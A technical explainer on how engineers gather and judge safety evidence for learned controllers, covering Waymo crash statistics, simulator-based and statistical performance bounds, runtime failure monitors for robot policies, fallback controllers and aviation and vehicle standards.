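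Neither source can adjust for time of day, because mileage data don't distinguish day from night, and none of these cities has much snow. The independent study also had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage. It could not calculate rates for any other company, so a good record for Waymo isn't evidence about its competitors.

### Evidence about a system that no longer exists

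These totals combine miles from a series of different systems. Waymo pools crashes from every software and hardware release because splitting them would leave too few for each. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total, and that safety researchers routinely group several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. In the IIHS study, 80% of the driverless miles date from 2024. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so chance could explain the change.

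Pooling data across releases shows whether the fleet has reduced crashes so far, but it is a poor guide to the latest release. Suppose that a fleet with Waymo's record drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks, and that one release doubles the rate of injury crashes. After that release's 16 million miles, the pooled rate would have risen from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, and the reported reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

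Counting each release separately avoids this but discards the evidence from earlier releases. Sixteen million miles would typically include about 11 injury crashes, enough to show that the release is safer than the average driver. But even if there were no deaths over that distance, this would only show that the death rate is below 3 per 16 million miles, about 17 times the American average. The developer would replace the software long before the fleet had driven the 275 million miles needed to test its death rate.

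Engineers can keep some of the old evidence if they know how much an update changes. Suppose a robot has completed 3,000 trials without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. An update then alters its behaviour in 1% of trials, and the old record still applies to the rest. If nothing is known about the altered trials, all of them might fail, so the limit rises to 1.1%. If the engineers then run 300 trials in the altered conditions without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate there is below 1%. That adds only 0.01% to the total, for a limit of 0.11%, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. This works only if the engineers can find every situation the update affects. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, and in a closed loop one different action can change everything that follows.

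A controller that learns continuously changes between trials, so no two trials test the same system. If an engineer discounts old trials by 1% for each new one, the whole history never counts for more than 100 current trials, and the 3/N rule gives a limit of at least 3%, however long the robot runs. Engineers usually let the system collect data all the time but change its behaviour only in tested steps. In Gao and colleagues' survey of physical AI, newly trained weights also need validation before release.

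Waymo tests every candidate release against fixed criteria before it goes on the road, and later uses the crash record to check that approval process. The record is then evidence about the process, which can stay the same while the software changes, rather than about an individual release. But each release then counts as only one trial. If 20 releases in a row were safe, and each was an independent trial, the chance that the next one is unsafe could still be as high as 14%.

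## Can performance be predicted before deployment?

A crash record shows how past releases performed, but developers have to decide whether to deploy a new release before it has one. They can predict the new controller's performance from a simulator, logs of an older controller, recorded runs of the new controller, or its learning curve so far.

### How far the simulator is from the machine

A simulated success rate is a useful forecast only if the simulator and the real system behave alike under the same controller. In *Context-Specific Validation of Data-Driven Models*, Bansal, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) use the model to design a controller for each task, run it on both the model and the real system, and measure how far apart the results are. The largest gap over all tasks shows how wrong a designer could be by relying on the model.

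Their main example is a pendulum that has to settle at a chosen angle, with a crude linear model learned from data. When the model and the pendulum received the same arbitrary inputs without feedback, they could end up far apart. With feedback controllers designed on the model, they differed by at most 0.3 radians for a target of 2 radians. If the controller brings the model to 2 radians, an engineer could therefore expect the pendulum to end between 1.7 and 2.3 radians.

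Each comparison takes a run on the machine, so Bansal and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation to choose the next task. It fits a Gaussian process to the gaps measured so far and tests the task where the gap could plausibly be largest. This search came within 1% of the largest gap after three samples, while random sampling was about 2.5% off after 60. The pendulum was itself a simulation. The method's guarantee also assumes that the gap varies smoothly from task to task.

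Akella, Rosolia and Ames (2021), in *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems*, turn such a gap into a performance bound. Their measure is the margin left before a safety limit at the worst moment of a run. If two runs differ by some amount, their margins can differ by at most that amount, so

worst average margin on the system ≥ worst average margin in the simulator − largest average gap.

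They applied this to a simulated Segway that must not tilt more than 0.95 radians. The simulator's worst average margin was at least 0.46 and the gap was at most 0.38. Subtracting another 0.08 for variation between runs left a lower bound of zero, with at least 84% confidence. Direct tests gave a better bound of 0.31 with 92% confidence, but took 385 runs instead of 128. Even the better bound applies only to the average margin minus a fifth of its standard deviation, so individual runs could still exceed the tilt limit.

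Measuring the gap requires running the true system, although the paper describes its method as avoiding direct tests of that system. The "true system" here was a noisier copy of the simulator. A follow-up, *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), adds the measured gap to the simulator as uncertainty, verifies controllers on that simulator and then runs them on hardware.

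Using one worst-case gap for every situation makes these bounds loose. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead bounds the simulator's error separately for each state and input, so a controller needs a wide margin only where the simulator is inaccurate.

### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

For an average success rate, an engineer can estimate the simulator's average error and correct for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this as follows:

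1. Draw many test scenes at random and run the policy on all of them in simulation.
2. Pick a few of those scenes at random and run the policy on them with the real robot too.
3. Take the average simulated score and add the average difference between real and simulated scores on the paired scenes.

If the simulated average is 0.70 and the real robot averages 0.08 lower on the paired scenes, the estimate is 0.62. Any constant error in the simulator cancels out, but error that varies from scene to scene makes the estimate noisier. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, their difference has a variance of 2(1 − ρ)σ². Even with unlimited simulation, the method is then more precise than real trials alone only if ρ is above 0.5.

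Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on picking up objects it had mostly not seen in training. With 60 paired objects, 700 simulated ones and a correlation of 0.72, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over 25% of the hardware trials. For a larger pretrained policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation saved no trials. The savings are modest, and the method also requires a 3D model of every real object.

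*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method that does not need pairs. It uses the same kind of evidence score as the sequential test for comparing two controllers, but keeps a separate score for each possible success rate μ. Each real trial multiplies the score for μ by 1 + λ(y − μ), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is a stake fixed before the trial. The method discards each μ whose score reaches 20, and the remaining values form the confidence interval.

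The simulators only affect the stake. Suppose they predict a 90% success rate and the candidate rate being tested is μ = 50%. The most aggressive form of Chen and Weng's formula then gives a stake of 1.6, so a success multiplies the score by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.2. Six successes in a row are enough to discard 50%, compared with fourteen at a stake of 0.5. If the simulators are wrong and the true rate is 50%, the multiplier averages 1 at any stake, so the chance of wrongly discarding 50% is at most 5%. The interval therefore remains valid even with poor simulators, though they can make it wider.

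In tests on synthetic data and three kinds of robot, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from the comparison methods. The reduction was 32% with 30 trials or fewer and only 10% with ten or fewer, where narrower intervals would be most useful. Two of the robots had no matching simulator, so Chen and Weng used a collection of invented score distributions instead. The intervals were still narrower, so much of the improvement seems to come from better stakes rather than from knowledge about the robot.

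### Searching for rare failures

Suppose an aircraft's landing controller fails only when a gust is more than four standard deviations above the mean. If gusts follow a normal distribution, this happens in about one landing in 32,000. Estimating a small probability p with a standard error of 10% takes about 100/p runs, so ordinary simulation would need 3.2 million landings.

Importance sampling draws the gusts from another distribution, q, under which failures are common. It then weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the true and simulated probability densities of gust x. If q has the same spread as p but is centred four standard deviations from the true mean, half the simulated landings fail. The weighted average then reaches the same precision after about 450 landings, about 7,000 times fewer than when gusts are drawn from p.

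The method works only if q can produce every kind of failure, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) points out. If the landing also fails when a gust is four standard deviations below the mean, the shifted distribution will almost never generate such a gust. The estimate will then be half the true value, even though its apparent error will be small. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) addresses this with a mixture of distributions that adapts to several failure regions. In the paper's numerical examples, this mixture accurately estimated probabilities from one in 100 down to one in 100,000.

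Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail rather than estimating the total probability of failure. A reinforcement learning algorithm controls the disturbances. Its reward is higher for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones, with a penalty if the run ends without a failure. For example, if gusts are normally distributed, three gusts of two standard deviations have a higher joint density than one gust of four with calm air before and after. If either sequence would cause a crash, the algorithm should choose the three moderate gusts.

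*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method's use on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The tests looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They covered encounters involving two or three aircraft and compared ACAS X with the older system it was to replace. The development team used the results to assess risk. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered failures that were more likely to occur, and did so with less computation, than the tree search used before.

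Engineers can learn what to fix from a failure found this way. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, because the search algorithm may have missed one or the simulator may lack the disturbance that causes it.

### Logs from an older controller

Off-policy evaluation uses logs of an old controller to estimate how well a new one would have performed. The old controller must have chosen its actions partly at random, with known probabilities. If it chose an action with probability 0.5 and the new controller would choose it with probability 0.75, the ratio for that step is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all its steps. The average of weight times reward over many logged runs is an unbiased estimate of the new controller's reward.

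The weights are the same as in importance sampling, but here each one is a product of ratios over many steps. A ratio of 1.5 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of about 3,300, so a few such runs can dominate the estimate.

Suppose the old controller chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. The ratio at each step is then 1.5 or 0.5. The weights average 1, but their squares average 1.25 to the power of the number of steps, which is 87 after 20 steps. As a rough guide, 1,000 logged runs then provide as much information as 12 runs of the new controller. After 50 steps, or five seconds of control at ten steps a second, the average square is about 70,000, and 1,000 logged runs provide less information than one run of the new controller.

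Small changes are much easier to evaluate. If the ratios are 1.05 and 0.95, 1,000 logged runs of 1,000 steps each are still worth about 80 new ones.

Many industrial controllers never act at random, which rules out this method. If a heating controller always switches on at 18 degrees, its logs don't show what would happen if it waited until 16. An engineer can fit a model to the logs and predict what would happen, but the prediction includes the model's error. Doubly robust estimators start from such a prediction and correct it with weighted real rewards, much as Badithela and colleagues correct a simulator with real trials. The correction is still very noisy when the new controller differs a lot from the one that produced the logs.

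### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses recorded runs of the finished controller to predict a limit for the next run. Suppose an engineer records how far a drone strays from its planned path on each of n test flights. To cover the next flight with probability 1 − α, the rule is to sort the n deviations and take the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The reasoning is that if all n + 1 flights come from the same conditions, the new deviation is equally likely to have any rank among them. For 99% coverage, the position is at most n only if n is at least 99. With exactly 99 flights, the limit is the largest deviation recorded.

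The 99% is an average over all the sets of 99 flights the engineer might have recorded. An unusually calm set gives a limit that is too small. The limit from 99 flights has a 5% chance of covering less than 97% of future ones, which agrees with the 3/N rule for failure-free trials. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 99% needs 299 flights.

The rule makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and works with any controller, including a neural network. But the calibration flights can't also be training data, because deviations would be smaller on the training flights than on new ones. In many projects every flight is expensive, so setting 299 aside may leave too few to design a good controller.

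Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, reduce the number of runs by concentrating on starting states where a learned model is unsure of the outcome. They simulate a drone that tries to overtake another before a gate, and use conformal prediction to correct their estimate of where the model is likely to be wrong. They report more accurate results from fewer samples than two earlier methods that sample at random.

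### Using the same data for design and guarantee

A controller usually performs better on the data that shaped it than on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds put a limit on this difference. Before looking at the data, the engineer chooses a distribution P over possible controllers. After looking, they choose another distribution, Q, which favours the controllers that did well. If r is Q's average failure rate on N recorded runs, a common form of the bound is

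true failure rate ≤ r + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)),

with confidence 1 − δ. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P.

Suppose P gives equal probability to 10,000 controllers and Q selects one of them. The divergence is ln(10,000), or 9.2. With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, the bound adds 9.5 percentage points to the observed failure rate. Reducing that margin to one point takes about 100,000 runs. For a neural network, the divergence can be far larger unless P already gives good controllers high probability. Engineers often set some data aside to find such a P.

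Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, avoid both the prior distribution and the separate test set. Their algorithm works with any design method:

1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training set.
2. Test the controller on every record not yet in the training set.
3. If it fails on any, add the one with the worst failure to the training set and redesign the controller.
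4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the controller passes on all the unused records.

The guarantee is stronger when the algorithm selects fewer records for training. The controller depends only on the selected records, yet it succeeds on all the others. If it often failed in new conditions, the algorithm would probably have had to select more records. By the paper's formula, when the algorithm selects 10 of 500 records, the controller's failure rate is at most 4.9%, with 99% confidence. Testing the controller on 100 held-back records without a failure would give a similar limit of 4.5%, but would leave only 400 records for the design.

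Paccagnan and colleagues compared the method with established ones in simulation. The guarantees in the table have a confidence of about 99%.

| Task | Records | Pick-to-Learn | Established method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cost of a one-state linear system below a threshold | 128 | Failure rate at most 29% (actual 16%) | PAC-Bayes: at most 35% (actual 18%) |
| Fly a drone to a target past obstacles in gusty wind | 50 | Success rate at least 64% | Robust design over a set of models: at least 38% |
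| Enclose the final state of an oscillator, missing at most 3.4% of cases | 2,000 | Area of 0.36 | Conformal prediction: area of 0.41 |

In a fourth experiment, the controller had to work for 10,000 random variations of a system. Once the variations became large, a standard method could not find one stability proof that covered all of them. Pick-to-Learn still produced a good controller because it had to design only for the variations it selected.

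The guarantees are tighter than the alternatives but still too weak for safety-critical use, since a drone operator would need a success rate well above 64%. In the linear-system and drone tasks, they also require an accurate model of the system or a way to replay the same disturbances on it. This is because each record is a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and the algorithm has to work out how every new controller would have responded to them. The guarantee covers new disturbances from the same source, but not errors in the model.

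### Extending the learning curve

Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 50 trials after one hour of training and in 5 of 50 after two. If its failure rate keeps halving whenever the training time doubles, it will reach 0.1% after 200 hours. But the drop from 10 failures to 5 could easily be chance. The results also fit a failure rate that is inversely proportional to the square of the training time, which would reach 0.1% after 14 hours, or to its square root, which would take 40,000 hours.

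For linear systems with quadratic costs, the 1/N law gives at least the shape of the curve. In the scalar example, it predicts that the excess cost will fall from 1% after 130 steps to 0.1% after 1,300. If the model's form is slightly wrong, so that it always underestimates a by 0.1, the excess cost is 2.6% and 1.7% instead. An engineer who could tell these cases apart at 130 steps would know which forecast to believe, but measuring the controller's average cost precisely enough takes about 40,000 steps, far more than the learning itself.

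No comparable law exists for robots that learn with neural networks, and the available experiments give little reason to trust extrapolation. The early part of the curve would not have shown that Schoellig and colleagues' predictive controller would match the exact model at 51 data points, or that Gallieri and colleagues' safe set would stop growing.

Prediction error is often easier to extrapolate than the failure rate because it falls more smoothly, but it can keep falling while the success rate hardly changes, as it did in Cheung and He's block-pushing task. A fitted curve can help an engineer decide whether another week of data collection is worthwhile, but it can't support a safety claim about a controller that doesn't exist yet.

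### The controller changes the conditions

These forecasts all assume that deployment will resemble the data. If calibration data guarantee 99% coverage and no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points in deployment, coverage will still be at least 94%. But the calibration data don't show how large the change will be.

New weather and worn parts cause some distribution shift, but a new controller also causes it by acting differently from its predecessor. Even if the chance of a different action is only one in 1,000 at each step, about 63% of 1,000-step runs will contain at least one.

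Relying on a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a warehouse vehicle predicts where people will walk, and conformal prediction shows that 99% of its errors are below 0.4 metres, based on data recorded while the vehicle kept two metres away from everyone. A new controller relies on this result and passes people at half a metre. They start to jump aside, so the errors grow and the 99% figure no longer holds. Recalibrating with the new controller gives a larger limit, which makes the vehicle keep further away and changes people's behaviour again.

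A simulator can include such reactions, but only if its designers know how people respond to a vehicle half a metre away. Off-policy evaluation can account for them if the old controller sometimes passed that close, but a cautious controller would not have done so. The engineer can instead reduce the passing distance in small steps, from 2 metres to 1.8 and then 1.6, and recalibrate after each one. Each forecast then extends only slightly beyond the conditions in its data, and the vehicle's next few hundred encounters show whether it was accurate.

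## How is performance monitored in service, and what happens when it falls?

Once a controller is in service, its operators can compare the forecast with what the system does. They also need to notice when performance starts to fall, because parts wear, loads change and the weather may differ from anything in the training data. A runtime monitor makes these checks and raises an alarm when the model or the controller no longer performs as expected.

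### What a monitor can watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The model no longer matches the system | Errors in conditions the controller isn't visiting at the moment |
| Cost achieved | A loss of performance, whatever the cause | The cause itself, and rare failures |
| Remaining safety margin | A limit close ahead | A slow loss of efficiency, or a margin calculated from a wrong model |
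| Unfamiliar inputs | Conditions outside the training data, before anything goes wrong | Failures in familiar conditions |
| Safety-filter interventions | A controller that heads for the limits more often | Dangers missing from the filter's own model |

The scalar system from earlier sections shows how the first two signals can mislead. Suppose wear raises a from 1.2 to 1.3, while the controller keeps the gain designed for 1.2. The model's prediction is now off by 0.1x. Since x is positive as often as it is negative, the average prediction error stays at zero, and a monitor that tracks only the average misses the change. The monitor has to check whether the errors rise and fall with x.

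The average cost does rise by 12%, from 1.95 to 2.19 per step. Relearning the model would reduce it by less than 2%, because even the best controller for the worn system has an average cost of 2.15. The rest of the increase occurs because the worn system is harder to control.

Counting the safety filter's interventions is a reliable way to monitor performance only while the filter's model is right. In Fisac and colleagues' fan experiment, a filter with an outdated error bound failed to keep the quadrotor off the ground.

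### Detecting a change step by step

A single large error may be chance, so a monitor needs a rule for combining many errors. The standard one is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. To detect a rise in the average error, it works as follows:

1. Divide each prediction error by its usual standard deviation. The result, z, normally averages 0.
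2. Choose the shift δ to look for, in standard deviations, and add δz − δ²/2 to a running score.
3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

For normally distributed errors, the amount added in step 2 is the logarithm of how many times more probable the error is after the shift than before it. With δ = 1, errors of 0.3, 1.5, 2.0 and −0.4 contribute −0.2, 1.0, 1.5 and −0.9, so the score stays at 0 after the first error, then moves to 1.0, 2.5 and 1.6. The contributions average −δ²/2 before the shift, so the score keeps returning to zero, and +δ²/2 afterward, so the score climbs.

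Setting h to ln(10,000), or about 9.2, guarantees that false alarms occur on average no more than once per 10,000 steps. The delay in detecting a real shift is roughly h divided by the average gain per step. For a shift of one standard deviation, this is 9.2/0.5, or about 18 steps. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, it is 9.2/0.02, or about 460 steps. False alarms are rarer in practice than the guaranteed limit, so an engineer could use simulation to lower h until they average one per 10,000 steps, which could cut the delays to about 15 and 220 steps.

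A monitor that tested each error separately, instead of keeping a running score, would be much slower. To have the same false-alarm rate, it would need a threshold of 3.7 standard deviations, and it would then take about 300 steps to detect the larger shift and 4,600 to detect the smaller one.

With the guaranteed threshold, halving the shift quadruples the detection delay, just as halving the tolerated error quadruples the data needed to estimate a parameter. Small degradations therefore take many interactions to detect and correct. In the worn scalar system, even when a test compares the errors with the state, its statistic grows by only about 0.0067 per step, so it needs around 1,400 steps to detect the change. A controller that had re-estimated the parameter a from those same steps would be within about 0.1% of the best cost.

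Changes in the rate of rare events take even longer to detect. If safety-filter interventions rise from one to three per 1,000 steps, the same kind of test needs about 7,000 steps to detect the increase, during which the filter will intervene about 21 times.

These delays apply when successive errors are independent and their normal level is known. A daily temperature cycle can push the errors in one direction for hours, which will trigger a false alarm unless the model accounts for temperature.

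Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, describe a monitor that makes no assumptions about the shape of the noise. It tracks a learned function B that is at least 1 outside the safe region and should never rise on average from one step to the next. If B never rises on average, the chance of leaving the safe region is at most B's starting value. The monitor keeps the same kind of evidence score as the sequential test for comparing two controllers, but multiplies it at every step by 1 + λ × (change in B), where λ is the stake. If the alarm is set to go off at a score of 20, at most 5% of healthy runs will trigger it.

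In a test on a learned robot policy, linking the alarm to a prepared intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the calculations took 0.43 milliseconds per step. An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer holds, but it doesn't mean the system is about to become unsafe. A sudden danger may also arise before the score has had time to grow.

### Monitors for learned robot policies

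Vision-language-action models usually don't predict the next state, so a monitor has no prediction errors to check. Researchers have instead built monitors that estimate during a run whether the robot will fail.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a small network that computes a score from the policy's internal features, the numbers the policy produces while turning an image into a movement. On simulated tasks absent from the network's training data, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The check takes less than a millisecond.

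Other monitors combine two signals. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are highly uncertain. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to judge the current camera images and another to predict where the proposed movement will lead, and either can raise the alarm.

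*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses failed runs only up to the moment of failure when training its monitor. The monitor can then learn the signs of an approaching failure rather than the appearance of one that has already happened.

| Monitor and test | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged | Timing of the alarm |
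|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, five simulated and real tasks | 91% | 35% | On average 30% of the way through the run |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA policy, ten simulated tasks | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 | On average 8% of a run before the failure |
| Liu and colleagues, π₀ policy, same tasks | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 | On average 4.5% of a run before the failure |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, tasks seen in training | 73% | 19% | Counted only if no later than the failure |
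| The same monitor, unseen tasks | 62% | 37% | Counted only if no later than the failure |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the policies and tasks differ. The warning times in Liu and colleagues' experiment are averages over several alarm settings and cover only the failures that the monitor detected. They also depend on failure times that a vision-language model estimated from the recordings.

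Unfamiliar inputs alone are a poor sign of failure, because a policy can often handle them. When Römer and colleagues let either of their two signals raise the alarm, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successful runs. Summing the scores over a short window reduced false alarms. Similarly, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after its score has stayed above the threshold for several frames in a row, so one noisy frame can't trigger it.

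Different signals also catch different failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, combines two checks. The first tests whether the robot's successive plans agree, and the second uses a vision-language model to assess progress from video. A robot that steadily carries out the wrong plan can pass the first check, but the second may detect the lack of progress.

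The last two rows show how distribution shift affects a monitor. Podolinsky and colleagues used conformal prediction to set a threshold for 20% false alarms, but the rate on unseen tasks was 37%. They also tried a stricter method that adds a minimum rate of early detection. If the data can't support both targets, it gives no threshold, so the engineer at least learns of the problem before deployment. With a 20% limit on false alarms and a 35% minimum for early detection, the method gave a threshold in only 7 of 14 experiments. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in five of those seven and the detection minimum in four.

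The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how often the policy fails. With the rates in the table's first row, 72% of alarms would be genuine if the policy failed in half its runs, but only about one in 39 would be if it failed in one run out of 100. In the second case, operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The usual response to an alarm is to switch to a fallback controller. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture or, especially in aviation, runtime assurance. A high-performance controller, which may be learned and impossible to verify, runs the system most of the time. A decision module checks the state at every step and can switch to a simpler, verified controller. Unlike a safety filter, which might change just one input, the switch replaces the whole controller.

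The switch comes in time if the fallback, once it takes effect, can still keep the system within its limits. The decision module must therefore allow for everything that could happen before its next check and during the actuator's delay.

The car in the earlier braking example travels at 20 metres per second and needs up to 33.3 metres to stop. If the module checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car may travel another 6 metres before it starts to slow, so the module has to switch at least 39.3 metres before an obstacle.

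A statistical test is too slow to trigger the switch. At ten steps a second, the car travels 36 metres before the alarm if the delay is 18 steps, and 920 metres if it is 460. The remaining distance should therefore trigger the switch, while the statistical test checks the assumptions behind that rule. If the prediction errors show that the brakes have weakened and the engineer can count on only 4 metres per second squared of deceleration, the stopping distance becomes 50 metres and the module has to switch earlier.

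The fallback must also work in the conditions that caused the alarm. If a broken sensor caused it, a fallback that depends on the same sensor offers little protection. A car can often stop at the roadside, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so its fallback needs to do much more. The module should wait until the system is well clear of the boundary before it hands control back, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly.

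### When an alarm is worth acting on

Detecting a failure is of little use if no available response can prevent it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy throughout each run, then returned to the saved states and repeatedly tried different responses.

One policy failed in 66 runs. Only 14 of those runs had a saved state from which the policy, by a cautious estimate, would succeed at least half the time if it continued. The researchers then added a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, releases the object if necessary and backs away before the policy tries again. With this option, 34 runs had a saved state from which either continuing or recovering would meet that threshold. In the other 32, neither response met it from any saved state, so a better monitor would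 also have needed a better fallback. In some other conditions, the scripted recovery made success less likely.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether stopping and restarting saves time overall. A correct alarm saves the rest of a doomed attempt, but a false one costs a reset and another attempt. If a share p of runs fail and the monitor catches a share d of those, alarms pay off when

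false-alarm rate < (p/(1 − p)) × d × (saving per failure caught)/(cost per false alarm).

For the policies tested, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate was only 2.0 to 3.3%, even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately. Most of the false-alarm rates in the table above are around ten times higher. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons based on the usual measures of detection and timing, but none of the 15 that tested whether using them was better than never intervening.

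The result doesn't carry over directly to dangerous machines, because every failure in these experiments was a timeout, which lost only time. In a plant where one run in 1,000 would fail and the monitor catches every failure, the break-even false-alarm rate is about 0.1% if a failure is as bad as an unnecessary stop, and about 10% if it is 100 times as bad.

### Monitors that share the policy's blind spots

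A monitor that relies on the policy's own features can fail in the same situations as the policy. Suppose a robot's vision network gives a closed glass door the same features as an open doorway. The robot drives into the glass, and a monitor that uses those features detects nothing unusual. According to the National Academies, novelty detection works only if the system has learned features that distinguish new objects from known ones.

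Römer and colleagues reuse the policy's image encoder in their monitor, because unusual features predict failure better than unusual pixels and the monitor then needs little training data. Podolinsky and colleagues also use the policy's internal features, as does *SAFE*. But a monitor that shares the policy's features may misread the same inputs as the policy. If a policy fails in one run out of 100 and an independent monitor misses a tenth of the failures, one run in 1,000 fails without warning. If half of the failures instead come from inputs that both misread, and the monitor misses a tenth of the rest, 5.5 runs in 1,000 fail without warning. A test set without those inputs would still show 90% detection.

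The sources disagree about how clearly a policy's internal features distinguish failing runs from successful ones. *SAFE* shows the features of failing runs gathering in a common "failure zone" across different tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues found little separation between success and failure. The findings may differ because the two papers plotted different policies. Liu and colleagues plotted features from OpenVLA, the policy on which *SAFE*'s monitor performed worst.

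Liu and colleagues train a separate vision network for their monitor, so it can be used with a policy it was not trained on. When they moved it from OpenVLA to π₀, its combined score for accuracy and early warning was 0.746, compared with 0.780 for a monitor trained on π₀. But the monitor uses the same kind of camera images as the policy, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both. A force sensor or a limit on motor current, like the reflex that protected Javed and colleagues' joystick robot, depends on neither the camera nor the network.

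### When to relearn

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause, which the alarm doesn't identify. A blocked sensor needs repair, a passing storm may need only a temporary fallback, and lasting wear may justify a new model. Relearning from a faulty sensor's data would build the fault into the model. The decision to relearn also depends on the expected gain. In the worn scalar system, relearning could recover only a small part of the lost performance.

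The model should be relearned mainly from data collected after the change, and at first there is little of it. A cautious fallback makes the shortage worse because it keeps the system in a narrow range of conditions and provides little excitation. When an alarm stops a run, operators also can't see whether the run would have failed, so they can't measure the false-alarm rate from stopped runs alone. In their real-robot tests, Liu and colleagues recorded alarms without acting on them so that the alarms could be compared with the outcomes, but this is safe only where failures are harmless.

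A new controller also makes the monitor's calibration out of date. Podolinsky and colleagues can retrain their monitor in 6.8 seconds, but calibrating it in simulation took 158 to 209 labelled runs, of which 92 to 120 were failures. On their real robot, they had only 12 to 14 successful runs for each calibration, too few for the stricter method. An aircraft operator could never collect 100 failures after each update, so it would have to calibrate the monitor in simulation or with successful runs alone.

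Continuous adaptation works best on small, gradual changes, because the controller can correct for them before a test would detect them. But once the controller adapts, evidence from earlier trials loses its value.

### What authorities and standards ask for

Official guidance calls for monitoring but offers few concrete methods. The National Academies consider continuous evaluation during operation necessary, yet found little about it in the research literature, standards or engineering practice. Their 2025 report is a research agenda, so it neither permits nor forbids learning in service, but it recommends research on algorithms that combine robustness with real-time adaptation. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) likewise complain that standards give high-level principles and leave the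 methods to interpretation. They suggest using recorded operating data to estimate the chance that a system will run without failure for, say, the next hour.

Aviation authorities have begun with models that stay fixed in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval. EASA expects the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the approved operating conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and takes an incremental approach that starts with learned AI. Neither document provides a worked-out route to approval for a flight controller that keeps learning in the air.

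UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is safe. Developers must also track safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in that argument still hold in service. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technologies, so it doesn't rule out learning in service, but developers must reassess the safety case when the product changes. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, also covers monitoring in the field and re-evaluation after changes. A car that modified its own controller on every trip would need reassessment after every trip, so under both documents it is more practical to collect data continuously and change the controller only in tested releases.
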